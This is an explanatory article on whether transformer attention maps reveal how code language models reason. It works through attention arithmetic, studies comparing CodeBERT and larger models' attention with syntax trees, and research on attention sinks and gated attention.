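# Can attention maps show how a code language model reasons?

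## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

An attention map is a table of numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, computes while it processes a text. Each number is the weight that one piece of the text carries when the network updates its representation of another piece. Displayed as a grid of light and dark cells, the table looks much like a picture of what the model was thinking about. Researchers have inspected such maps for ordinary language since 2017 and have since begun inspecting them for code language models. That term covers both transformers trained wholly or largely on source code and general models that people use to write code.

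Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and remarked that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models". Their appendix has diagrams in which the verb "making" connects to the distant words "more difficult". In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) presented BertViz, a tool for drawing attention maps, but acknowledged that their value for explaining individual predictions may be limited. Code is a good place to test how much attention maps explain, because a program has an exact grammar to compare a map with, and anyone can edit a line and see whether the model's output changes.

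### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers use some variant of byte-pair encoding, which mainly optimises text compression, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026). The resulting tokens need not follow a programming language's grammar. Python treats `exit_code` as one name, for example, while a model may receive it as three tokens. The cells of an attention map therefore need not line up with the units of the program, and a researcher who wants to compare the two has to decide how to merge cells. The mismatch can also affect what models do. In the experiments of *TokDrift* (2025), rewrites that changed a program's tokens but not its meaning could change the output of all nine code models tested, including the larger ones.

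The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer). This vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one position to another, followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In a model that generates text, a final step converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

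The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned parameters and therefore its own map. The models in *AttentionViz* (2023), a tool for viewing all heads at once, had 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 maps for every input. Vig counts 384 for the larger version of BERT, a 2018 language model. Each map has one cell for every pair of tokens, so a 500-token file gives 250,000 cells per head.

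### One row by hand

Each head multiplies the vector of every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Vaswani and colleagues combine them as follows:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors have large magnitudes and point the same way. Dot products tend to grow with d, and dividing by √d compensates for this. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each scaled dot product and divides by the total for the row, so that each row becomes weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. These weights are the attention map.

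If each symbol in the Python line `x = 1 + 2` is one token, the row for `1` might have scaled scores of 2 for `x`, 1 for `=` and 0 for `1` itself.

| | `x` | `=` | `1` | `+` | `2` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| e to the power of the score | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show the causal mask. A decoder, a model that writes code one token at a time, has to predict each token without access to it, so the mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity. Half of a decoder's map is therefore empty. For instance, the link between an opening bracket and its closing bracket can only appear in the closing bracket's row. Encoder models such as BERT and CodeBERT, a related model for code, have no such mask, so every token can attend to every other.

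Softmax also makes the weights relative. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the row exactly as it is, and the row sums to 1 even if no key fits the query at all. (In practice much of the weight often lands on the first token in such cases, which researchers call an attention sink.)

The head then multiplies each token's value vector by the token's weight and adds up the results. Suppose the value vectors are only two numbers long: (1, 0) for `x`, (0, 1) for `=` and (0, 5) for `1`. The sum is (0.67, 0.69), and most of the second number comes from `1`, the token with the smallest weight in the row. Different values would give a different output from the same row, but the map doesn't show the values.

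### How people draw the maps

Attention is usually drawn as a heatmap, with a row for each token that receives information, a column for each token that supplies it, and a colour showing each weight. A line diagram instead prints the tokens in two columns and joins them with lines that are thicker or brighter for larger weights. Vig's tool uses lines, with a colour for each head, and adds an overview with a thumbnail of every head in the model. These drawings make some patterns easy to spot. In GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, Vig found a head in which every word attends to the word before it, which appears as a diagonal stripe on a heatmap. Another head spreads its weight about evenly over the preceding words, and others pick out paired brackets and quotation marks.

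Each input produces 144 or more maps, and averaging them can mislead in two ways. If one head in a layer of twelve puts a weight of 0.9 on a crucial token and the other eleven ignore it, the layer's average weight on that token is only 0.075. And if one head attends only to the previous token and another only to the first, their average shows an even split that neither head computed. Elhage and colleagues show that each head has its own matrices for what it carries and that the layer adds up the heads' outputs, so an averaged weight does not correspond to any quantity in the network. The average can still fairly summarize a pattern that most heads in a layer share.

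For code, the natural thing to hold a map against is the syntax tree, which a parser builds from the program to show what belongs to what. For the line above, the tree that Python's own parser builds has this shape:

```
Assign
├── Name: x
└── BinOp
    ├── Constant: 1
    ├── Add
    └── Constant: 2
```

In the text, `1` is two tokens away from both `x` and `2`. In the tree, it shares a parent with `2` but not with `x`. A head should treat the two pairs differently if it follows the grammar, but not if it follows only distance.

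In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) show CodeBERT's attention on a short Python snippet as a heatmap and as a line diagram. The heatmap averages the heads of layer 5 and has bright rectangles, one of which covers `if exit_code is not None`, whose tokens all sit under the same branch of the syntax tree. The line diagram shows a single head in that layer and connects `if`, `exit_code`, `not` and `None`. They treat this one example as a hint that calls for measurement over many programs.

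### What the map omits

The hand-worked row showed that an attention map leaves out the values. Elhage and colleagues make the more general point that where a head takes information from is separate from what information it takes. Queries and keys determine the source, while a different pair of matrices determines the content. Two heads could therefore have identical maps on a program even though one carries variable names and the other carries indentation depth.

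An attention map leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. These layers process each position separately, so they have no token-to-token weights to plot. Suppose a model has to work out what `x` equals after `x = 1 + 2`. An attention head may bring information about both numbers to the same position, and a feed-forward layer may then add them. The map would show the attention to the two numbers but not the addition.

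An attention map also doesn't show why a query matched a key. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions a beloved Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Knowing that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" explains very little unless we also know why it attended there and not to another word. The paper's method splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that represent recognisable properties. One feature that mattered represented "name of an aunt or uncle". When the researchers removed it from the keys at "Sally" in a small share of the heads, the model stopped repeating the name and offered generic aunts' names instead.

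A head may respond to something other than the visible token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that puts a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when it processes "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had added Zambia-related features to the vector at that "a". The tokens alone don't show those features, so the weight looks like noise. The later head tends to link a place to something that does not belong with it, and when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

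Tools for this problem are recent. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still write that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token". That seems a little strong given the work of Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, but their method has gaps. It breaks down the score of one pair of tokens, while the weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the row, and they have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) approach the same question by searching for the small part of each vector that causes the attention on a given pair.

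### Three claims in one phrase

When someone says that an attention map reveals how a model reasons about code, the phrase can carry three claims of very different strength.

The mildest claim is that the map matches the structure of the code. A correlation between heavy weights and syntax trees is enough to support this, if the two coincide across many programs more often than chance. The comparison needs a sensible baseline, because neighbouring tokens often belong to the same construct, so a head that attends to the previous token will match the syntax tree some of the time without any sensitivity to grammar. Even a perfect match does not show whether the model uses that structure.

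A stronger claim is that the weights identify the tokens on which the output depended. An explanation is faithful if it identifies those tokens correctly, and plausible if it makes sense to people. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, stress that a map can easily be plausible without being faithful, and that only an intervention can show whether it is faithful. Suppose a model completes `print(` with `x` a few lines after `x = 1 + 2`, and some head gives the earlier `x` a heavy weight. Renaming that `x` to `y` and rerunning the model tests whether the token mattered, but it does not test the map, because the change affects every head. Testing the map requires changing the weight itself, or removing the head (an ablation), while leaving everything else in place. A null result is also hard to interpret, because another head may do the same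 job. When Kamath and colleagues disturbed some heads, later heads compensated, and holding the later heads' attention fixed cut the number of heads they had to disturb by more than half.

The strongest claim about an attention map is that it shows the steps of the computation. Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism in small two-layer models that illustrates how much this claim requires. Suppose the tokens `x =` occur early in a file and a later line begins with `x`. A head in the second layer, which they call an induction head, attends from the new `x` to the old `=` and raises the probability that `=` comes next. It can find the right place only because a head in the first layer has already added information to each position about the token before it. The map of that first-layer head is a diagonal stripe, and someone who saw only the map would have no reason to connect it with the copying.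 To establish the mechanism, the researchers had to work out from the parameters what each head matches and what information it carries, then check their account on new input. They used repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary statistics about which token follows which don't help, and the heads still found the earlier occurrence.

People easily confuse these claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts the evidence in interpretability research into associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened in the same case if something had been different), and finds that papers often report associations in the language of interventions or counterfactuals. Interventions also have limits. If changing one component on one prompt changes the answer, that supports a claim about that prompt, but it does not show that the component is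 the mechanism for the behaviour in general, or that the same account will hold on an untested program.

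## CodeBERT: do attention maps follow the syntax tree?

CodeBERT is an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained to fill in hidden tokens in programs and their natural-language descriptions. After publishing a single heatmap, Wan and colleagues ran a count over thousands of programs and concluded that attention "aligns strongly" with syntax. This was the strongest early evidence that attention maps match code structure. Two years later, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) re-examined the method on more and larger models in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* and concluded that the maps miss most of the structure. The two groups mostly measured different things, and both results are narrower than they sound.

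### The count over 5,000 snippets

Wan and colleagues drew 5,000 snippets at random from the training part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from GitHub on which CodeBERT had itself trained. For each of the 144 heads they kept the weights above a threshold θ of 0.3 and computed what share of them joined two tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree:

$$p=\frac{\#\{\,c\in C,\ i,\ j:\ \alpha_{i,j}(c)>\theta\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{parent}(i)=\mathrm{parent}(j)\,\}}{\#\{\,c\in C,\ i,\ j:\ \alpha_{i,j}(c)>\theta\,\}}$$

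Here C is the set of snippets, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j in snippet c, and # is the number of cases that meet the conditions in the braces. The researchers ignored weights on the marker tokens that CodeBERT adds to its input, and skipped heads with fewer than 100 weights above the threshold.

In CodeBERT's best head (layer 11, head 1), 67.25% of the heavy weights joined siblings in the syntax tree. GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture but also trains on data flow, meaning which variable gets its value from which. Its best head, in layer 12, reached 59%. Wan and colleagues found the highest scores in the deeper layers, which they thought were better at capturing long-distance relationships.

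The threshold of 0.3 came from *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), a study of models trained on protein sequences, which used it to balance selecting confident weights against keeping enough data. Wan and colleagues left the effect of other thresholds to future work. *BERTology Meets Biology* calls its analyses of this kind "purely associative" because they don't establish a causal link between attention and a model's behaviour.

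They did worry about heads that follow position and ignore content. A head that always attends to the next token, for instance, has nearly the same map on every program. Their variability score measures how much a head's map changes between snippets:

$$\mathrm{Variability}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\alpha_{i,j}(c)-\bar{\alpha}_{i,j}|}{2\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\alpha_{i,j}(c)}$$

The bar marks the average weight between two positions over all snippets. A head with an identical map on every snippet scores 0, and the 2 in the denominator keeps the score from exceeding 1. A head in layer 5 that spreads its weight about evenly scored 0.25, whereas Wan and colleagues describe their best-aligned head as dependent on content. They scored only the first ten tokens of each snippet, which gave them enough data at every position. In a collection of whole functions, those tokens will mostly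 be the function's name and parameters, so the score is weak evidence of how a head behaves inside a loop or a condition.

### Rebuilding the tree from attention

Wan and colleagues also tried to reconstruct syntax trees without any training for the task. They compared the attention map's rows for each pair of neighbouring tokens, split the program where neighbouring rows differed most, and repeated this within each part until only single tokens remained. In `x = 1 + 2`, a large difference between the rows for `=` and `1` would cause a split there, keeping `1 + 2` together.

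They compared the results with trees built without a model. Program trees tend to lean to the right, so the strongest baseline was the right-branching tree, which splits off the first token, then the second, and so on to the end. The table gives F1 scores in percent for Python. F1 combines the share of the rebuilt tree's nodes that occur in the real tree with the share of the real tree's nodes that the rebuilt tree recovers.

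| | All nodes | Parameter lists | Assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 16.9 | 20.3 | 13.0 |
| Right-branching tree | 26.4 | 44.1 | 8.3 |
| CodeBERT, token vectors before the first layer | 19.1 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| CodeBERT, attention | 45.4 | 41.0 | 70.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT, attention | 51.3 | 96.0 | 72.9 |

This seems to be better evidence than the 67%, because it comes with a baseline and the attention clearly beats it overall. The margin is probably somewhat inflated, because Wan and colleagues report the best result among the layers and distance functions they tried, while the right-branching tree gives only one result. On parameter lists, CodeBERT did slightly worse than the right-branching tree. When they added an explicit bias towards right-leaning trees, the overall scores rose to 50.2 for CodeBERT and 54.8 for GraphCodeBERT, so the attention had not fully captured even the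 simple tendency of syntax trees to lean right.

The reconstruction also doesn't require siblings to attend to each other. Two tokens can have similar rows because both attend to a third token, so the reconstruction can group them correctly even when the map has no heavy weight between them. A method that looks only for heavy weights would miss this structure.

### What the threshold leaves out

Anand and colleagues took 3,000 Python functions from the CodeSearchNet test set, removed comments and documentation, and examined models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. In each attention map, they counted two tokens as linked if the weight between them exceeded a threshold. Precision, which Wan and colleagues had measured, is the share of a head's links that are also in the syntax tree. Recall is the share of the tree's links that the head also has.

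The line `x = 1 + 2` shows how far the two can diverge. In a tree that keeps operators as separate leaves, `x` and `=` share one parent, while `1`, `+` and `2` share another. Counting both directions, there are 2 + 6 = 8 correct links between siblings. Suppose one head always gives a weight of 0.9 to the next token, and another gives 0.2 to each sibling of the current token. When the current token is `1`, `+` or `2`, the second head also gives 0.1 to `=`. Both heads give their remaining weight to a marker token that the count ignores.

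| Head | Threshold | Links | Correct links | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 38% | 0.50 |
| Siblings | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | undefined |
| Siblings | 0.05 | 11 | 8 | 73% | 100% | 0.84 |

At an attention threshold of 0.3, the analysis misses the sibling head, which follows the syntax tree. At 0.05, that head's map includes every correct link, but ranking heads by precision still puts the next-token head above it. Ranking by F-score, which is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, puts the sibling head first.

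Anand and colleagues found much the same in real models. At a threshold of 0.3, precision was high and recall very low, and the heads with the best precision often did little more than attend to the next token. For most heads, the F-score peaked at a threshold of 0.05, which they adopted. At that threshold, the best head in each layer contained roughly 30–40% of the syntactic links and about 50% of the data-flow links, which connect a variable to the source of its value.

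They also stress that a threshold of 0.3 excludes over 99.5% of all attention weights. In CodeBERT, only 0.14% exceed it. But the real problem with the earlier method is its low recall. A high exclusion rate is unavoidable at this threshold because the weights in each row sum to 1, so at most three of them can be larger than 0.3. In a 300-token program, at least 99% of the weights must therefore fall below the threshold, whatever the model has learned.

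Recall also has an upper limit, however. The tokens `(`, `a`, `,`, `b` and `)` in a parameter list share a parent, so each has four siblings, but no row can have four weights above 0.3. The lower threshold allows up to 19 links per row, but a Python list of 15 numbers has 31 tokens under one parent, including the commas and brackets. Some of the missing 60–70% therefore could not have appeared in any single head's map.

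A more serious limitation is that these recall figures describe one head at a time. Anand and colleagues infer that the attention values as a whole fail to encode most code relations, but this doesn't follow if different heads encode different relations. One head might link brackets while another links the two sides of an assignment, and each would have low recall even if the layer's heads together had all the links. Testing the broader conclusion would require pooling the links from all heads and counting how many are wrong.

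### Keywords and names

Anand and colleagues' most specific finding is about links between syntactic tokens (keywords, operators and brackets) and identifiers (the names of variables and functions). In one CodeBERT head they illustrate, `if` attends to the related token `is` but not to `ignore`, the variable in the same condition.

They measured the distance between a map and the syntax tree by counting the links that must be added to or removed from the map to match the tree's, then dividing by the number of tokens. They did this once with only the links among syntactic tokens and once with the full syntax graph, which also includes links that involve identifiers. The distance was 1.5 to 2 times as large for the full graph. They conclude from this that the maps don't contain the links between syntactic tokens and identifiers.

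Each additional link in the tree raises the distance by one if the map lacks it, but lowers the distance by one if the map has it, because that link no longer has to be removed. A net increase therefore shows only that the map lacks more than half of the additional links; it may still have some of them.

The way long names are handled may also contribute. When a name has several tokens, Anand and colleagues average their weights, as Wan and colleagues did. If `if` gives 0.04 to each of the three tokens of `exit_code`, the name receives 0.12 in total but is counted as 0.04, which is below the threshold. A short keyword with the same total would pass. I don't expect this to explain the whole effect, because data-flow links, which run from name to name, survive the same averaging fairly well.

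### Does attention to the next token explain the high scores?

Anand and colleagues argue that a code token is always syntactically related to the next one unless a line break intervenes, so a head that attends to the next token automatically gets high precision. They slightly overstate this, because in `x = 1 + 2` the neighbours `=` and `1` have different parents in the syntax tree. But the other three neighbouring pairs in that line are siblings, so the concern is reasonable.

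However, in a footnote to their definition of a syntactic relation, Wan and colleagues exclude pairs that are "adjacent in textual appearance". Anand and colleagues do not address this footnote. On the most natural reading, neighbouring tokens never count as a match, so the precision of the next-token head in the worked example drops from 75% to zero. It is unclear whether neighbours are also excluded from the denominator. If they are, a pure next-token head has no weights left and fails the 100-weight minimum. In either case, such a head could not have scored 67.25% if the code followed the footnote.

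The two papers also show different heads. Anand and colleagues use a head in layer 9 as their example, and they count neighbours as matches. Wan and colleagues also show a next-token head, in layer 2, but as a contrast to their best head. So the objection holds for precision scores that include neighbours but probably doesn't apply to the published figure of 67.25%.

Excluding neighbours doesn't remove the influence of position, though. In `x = y`, the two variables are siblings and two tokens apart, so a head that always looked two tokens ahead would match the tree. Wan and colleagues do not report how often tokens at a given distance share a parent, so it's hard to tell how impressive 67% is.

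### A comparison with fixed distances

In *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared attention maps with syntax. They annotated 18,701 Python functions with 1.34 million syntactic relations of 43 types, leaving out functions that CodeBERT had seen in training. For each type, they picked the best-performing head and measured how often its largest weight fell on the first token of the correct target. The baseline didn't use the model. It always chose the token a fixed number of positions ahead, using the distance that worked best for each type.

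The fixed-distance baseline scored 43.6%, higher than GraphCodeBERT at 39.3% and CodeBERT at 33.1%. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as CodeBERT but was trained only on ordinary text, scored 34.5%. On English sentences, CodeBERT beat the baseline by 59.3% to 47.1%. Shen and colleagues point out that related words in English are usually close together, while related tokens in code can be over 100 positions apart.

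Their breakdown for CuBERT, another code model of the same kind, shows where attention helps (scores in percent):

| Relation in Python | Best CuBERT head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| `if` to its `else` | 92.7 | 5.7 |
| `if` to the start of its body | 31.5 | 23.1 |
| Assigned variable to its value | 39.8 | 71.2 |
| Function name to its arguments | 59.3 | 93.2 |

The distance from `if` to `else` varies, so a fixed distance doesn't work there, and the head's success shows that it responds to content, though it seems to respond largely to the keyword. In one example with a `while` inside the body of the `if`, the head attended to `while` and missed the `else`. In 45 of the 50 function-call errors that Shen and colleagues inspected in Python, attention went to a bracket, which is often right beside the correct answer. A more lenient score, which accepts any token of the target, closes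 most of the gap. CuBERT then gets 64.3% and the fixed distance 63.6%, although CodeBERT still scores lower, at 56.0%.

These numbers don't contradict those of Wan and colleagues, because a head can place two thirds of its heavy weights on siblings and still miss most of the relations in a program. But these numbers make it hard to describe CodeBERT's attention as a good parser.

### Shallow or deep layers?

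The groups also disagree about where in the network the match is best. Wan and colleagues found the best match in the last layers, while Anand and colleagues saw recall decline there in encoder models such as CodeBERT. The results in *CAT-probing* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) agree with those of Anand and colleagues. Among token pairs that have a large attention weight, a short distance in the tree, or both, its score is the fraction that have both, so missed and spurious relations each lower it. The score generally fell from earlier to later layers in all four models and all four programming languages tested.

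There is no need to pick a winner here. Chen and colleagues averaged the 12 heads in each layer, whereas Wan and colleagues highlighted the most precise one. A deep layer may contain one very selective head among eleven that put their weight on a few special tokens, which is the explanation that Chen and colleagues offer for the decline. (Their tree also has extra links between neighbouring tokens, so it rewards attention to neighbours that Wan and colleagues exclude.)

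Wan and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict the distance between two tokens in the syntax tree from the tokens' vectors. The correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.85 in layer 5, compared with 0.60 for the vectors before the first layer. The vectors therefore reflect the tree best in the middle of the network, well before the layers where Wan and colleagues found the most precise heads.

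### Larger models match less

Anand and colleagues found that larger models had less code structure in their attention maps, and that fine-tuning did not increase it. CodeGen, a decoder with 3.7 billion parameters, had hardly any in its deeper layers. Yet the larger models write better code. Anand and colleagues suggest that this is because the models memorised code and because test problems leaked into the training data. They also argue that the models cannot work out which path a program will take, because keywords such as `if` and `while` do not attend to the expressions that control them, and that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers.

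That is a lot to infer from attention maps, partly because of the causal mask. In a decoder such as CodeGen, `if` can never attend to the condition that follows it, however well the model handles conditions. The mask also limits recall to 50% if the count includes both directions of each link. Anand and colleagues describe no correction for this.

Their own tests on the models' internal vectors also weaken the inference. They took the last-layer vectors of keyword-identifier pairs, grouped the pairs by whether the tokens were siblings in the tree, and checked whether new pairs fell into the right group. CodeGen's vectors put 83% of siblings and 77% of non-siblings in the right group. GraphCodeBERT, a much smaller encoder, scored 86% and 75%. On the two kinds of data-flow link, CodeGen scored 86% and 92%, and GraphCodeBERT scored 94% and 93%. Both did worse on unrelated pairs (63% and 71%,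 respectively). So the relations that barely show in CodeGen's maps are about as easy to recover from its vectors as from GraphCodeBERT's.

Anand and colleagues put more weight on a harder test, in which they tried to recover the exact distance between a keyword and an identifier in the tree. CodeGen's accuracy was between 54% and 68% depending on the distance, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. They consider this too low for telling similar constructs apart. But GraphCodeBERT's range was 49% to 79%, so this test doesn't show a collapse in the larger model either. In all of these tests, the model may not use the information that a researcher can extract from its vectors.

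Information can pass from one token to another even if no map shows a direct link between them. If `is` attends to `ignore` in one layer and a later token attends to `is` in the next, the later token can receive information about `ignore` even though its own weight on `ignore` is close to zero. Larger models have more layers, which allow more of these indirect paths. Attention weights also don't measure the size of the vectors they multiply, which a norm-based analysis of CodeBERT accounted for. The mismatch between maps and performance looks more like a limit of the maps than proof that the models don't follow program flow, though the available tests don't settle it.

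The stronger reading has nevertheless spread. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) cites the 2024 result, from a paper he co-wrote, as a sign that language models in general lack the representations needed to write reliable queries for program analysis. In his experiment, models of 7 to 72 billion parameters either wrote queries directly or filled in a fixed form that ordinary software turned into a query. Every model did better with the form. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, for instance, gave 58% correct results with the form and 43% when it wrote queries directly. However, Narasimhan did not examine attention, and he notes that the query language is rare in training data, which could explain the difference without any gap between keywords and identifiers.

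### Newer models

Neither count appears to have been rerun on models from 2025 or 2026, so the claim about larger models still rests on older code models. Newer studies of attention use different measures. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) tests how well short, automatically written programs can reproduce a head's attention pattern. The fit improved with model size and was better for decoders than for BERT. The paper suggests that this is because each head can have a narrower role in a model with more heads. If so, the attention maps of larger models may be quite regular without following the syntax tree.

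*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as it predicts a program's output, a task closer to the question of program flow. Successful runs had stronger attention to the code and a more selective division of that attention among the late-layer heads. This result compares attention to the code with attention to the prompt's instructions, so it doesn't show whether the heads follow syntax. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts attention maps by their shape and by whether the model's output was correct, but doesn't compare them with a syntax tree.

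*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) starts from the output instead, looking for the heads that help a code model choose the right number of closing parentheses. It finds that several heads affect this choice, including one in layer 27 that pushes the model towards two closing parentheses even when the code needs three or four.

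## Where the weight goes and what is carried: separators, first tokens and vector sizes

Counting heavy weights is informative about a model only if those weights mark tokens that matter, and often they don't. When no token is useful to a head, the head must still distribute its full weight among them. Even a large weight has little effect if the value vector is small. And after a few layers, the vector at each position holds information from many tokens, not just the one labeled on the heatmap.

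### Unused weight on the separator

BERT's input has a marker at the start and a separator after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens through the model and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator. Each segment contains two separators, so even attention would give them only about 1/64 of the total.

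Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. They also found that more than 90% of the weight in the separator's own row went to the separators themselves. If the separator were collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read, that row should spread widely over the text. Finally, they calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, changing that attention would have very little effect.

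This is decent evidence that the separator's content hardly matters, but it only covers small changes in the weight on the separator. Removing all of that weight would shift it to other tokens and add their content to the head's output.

### The first token in decoders

In Llama-2-7B, a text generator, the heads in every layer after the first two give heavy weight to the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to save memory by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but this ruined the model's predictions. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced this to 5.40. Replacing the original four tokens with line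 breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their content.

A model can depend heavily on tokens that contribute little themselves, because the weight they take reduces the head's output. Suppose a head gives 0.9 to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and 0.06 and 0.04 to two others. If we delete the first token, softmax gives the other two 0.6 and 0.4, and the head's output becomes about ten times as large. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore describes the sink as an implicit gate, because the head's output is roughly what the other tokens would produce alone, multiplied by 1 minus the sink's weight. A bright first column in an attention map thus indicates how active the head is, not which token it uses.

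Xiao and colleagues attribute the large weights on the first tokens to the causal mask, which lets all later tokens attend to them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token can't attend to any other token, so attention never brings information from other tokens into its vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much smaller than those of other tokens. It still gets large weights because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

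Sinks may also keep a model from mixing its tokens' information too thoroughly, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much more strongly to other positions without the start marker. Removing the marker may also give the model a kind of input that was rare in its training, which could explain part of the difference. If they are right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they report evidence for both. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention went to the start marker.

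This could partly explain why Anand and colleagues found so little code structure in the maps of larger models. If the first token receives 0.8 of the weight in a row, at most three other weights in that row can exceed 0.05, the low threshold they used.

Researchers agree less about how sinks arise and whether they are always empty. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's processing of position, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink in tests that included code. But some models without these components also have sinks, so the paper concludes that no mechanism is universal. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the no-op reading with one in which the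 model stores information at the sink for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on models that process both images and text, in which the sink appears to hold information about the whole input. A sink can also serve as a threshold that other tokens' scores have to exceed, as in one small model of Python code. Deleting the first column from every heatmap is therefore not a safe way to clean them up.

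### Models with weaker sinks

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a separate switch should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Y is the head's usual output, X holds the vectors entering the attention layer, and W_θ contains learned parameters. The function σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gates are near 0, the head contributes almost nothing for the current token, whatever its attention map looks like.

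With gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 it fell from 83% to 4%. The models also performed slightly better. A gated model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, solved 37.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 34.2% for the ordinary model. That is only six more of the 164 problems, but scores on most of the other tests also improved. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked two smaller models through training and found the same difference: first-token attention rose sharply in the middle and later layers of the ordinary model but stayed much lower in the gated one.

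Attention maps from a gated model should be easier to read, because less of the weight is in one column. But they don't show the gate, so a heatmap can show a clear link that contributes almost nothing when a head attends sharply to one variable while its gate is close to 0.

Another approach changes softmax so that a row of weights can sum to less than 1. Xiao and colleagues tested a version that adds 1 to the denominator:

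$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(x)_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If three tokens each score −5, ordinary softmax gives each a third of the weight, while this version gives each about 0.007. This was not enough to stop a model with 160 million parameters from relying on its first few tokens. Training with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text worked better, and the model then needed only that token and the recent ones.

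A learned sink replaces the fixed 1 with a value the model learns. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of such a sink, modelled on the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The learned sink absorbed most of the unused weight in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design.

### Attention to code and to English

It isn't clear whether models treat markers differently in code than in English. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (Sharma and Fard, 2022) compared a BERT model trained from scratch on Java functions with the English model that Clark and colleagues had examined. Average attention to the start marker and the separator ranged from 0 to 0.10 across heads for Java, compared with 0 to 0.6 for English. Identifiers received 30–45% of the attention in all but the last layer, where punctuation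 such as semicolons and braces received the most. Data types received the least, although Java relies on them heavily.

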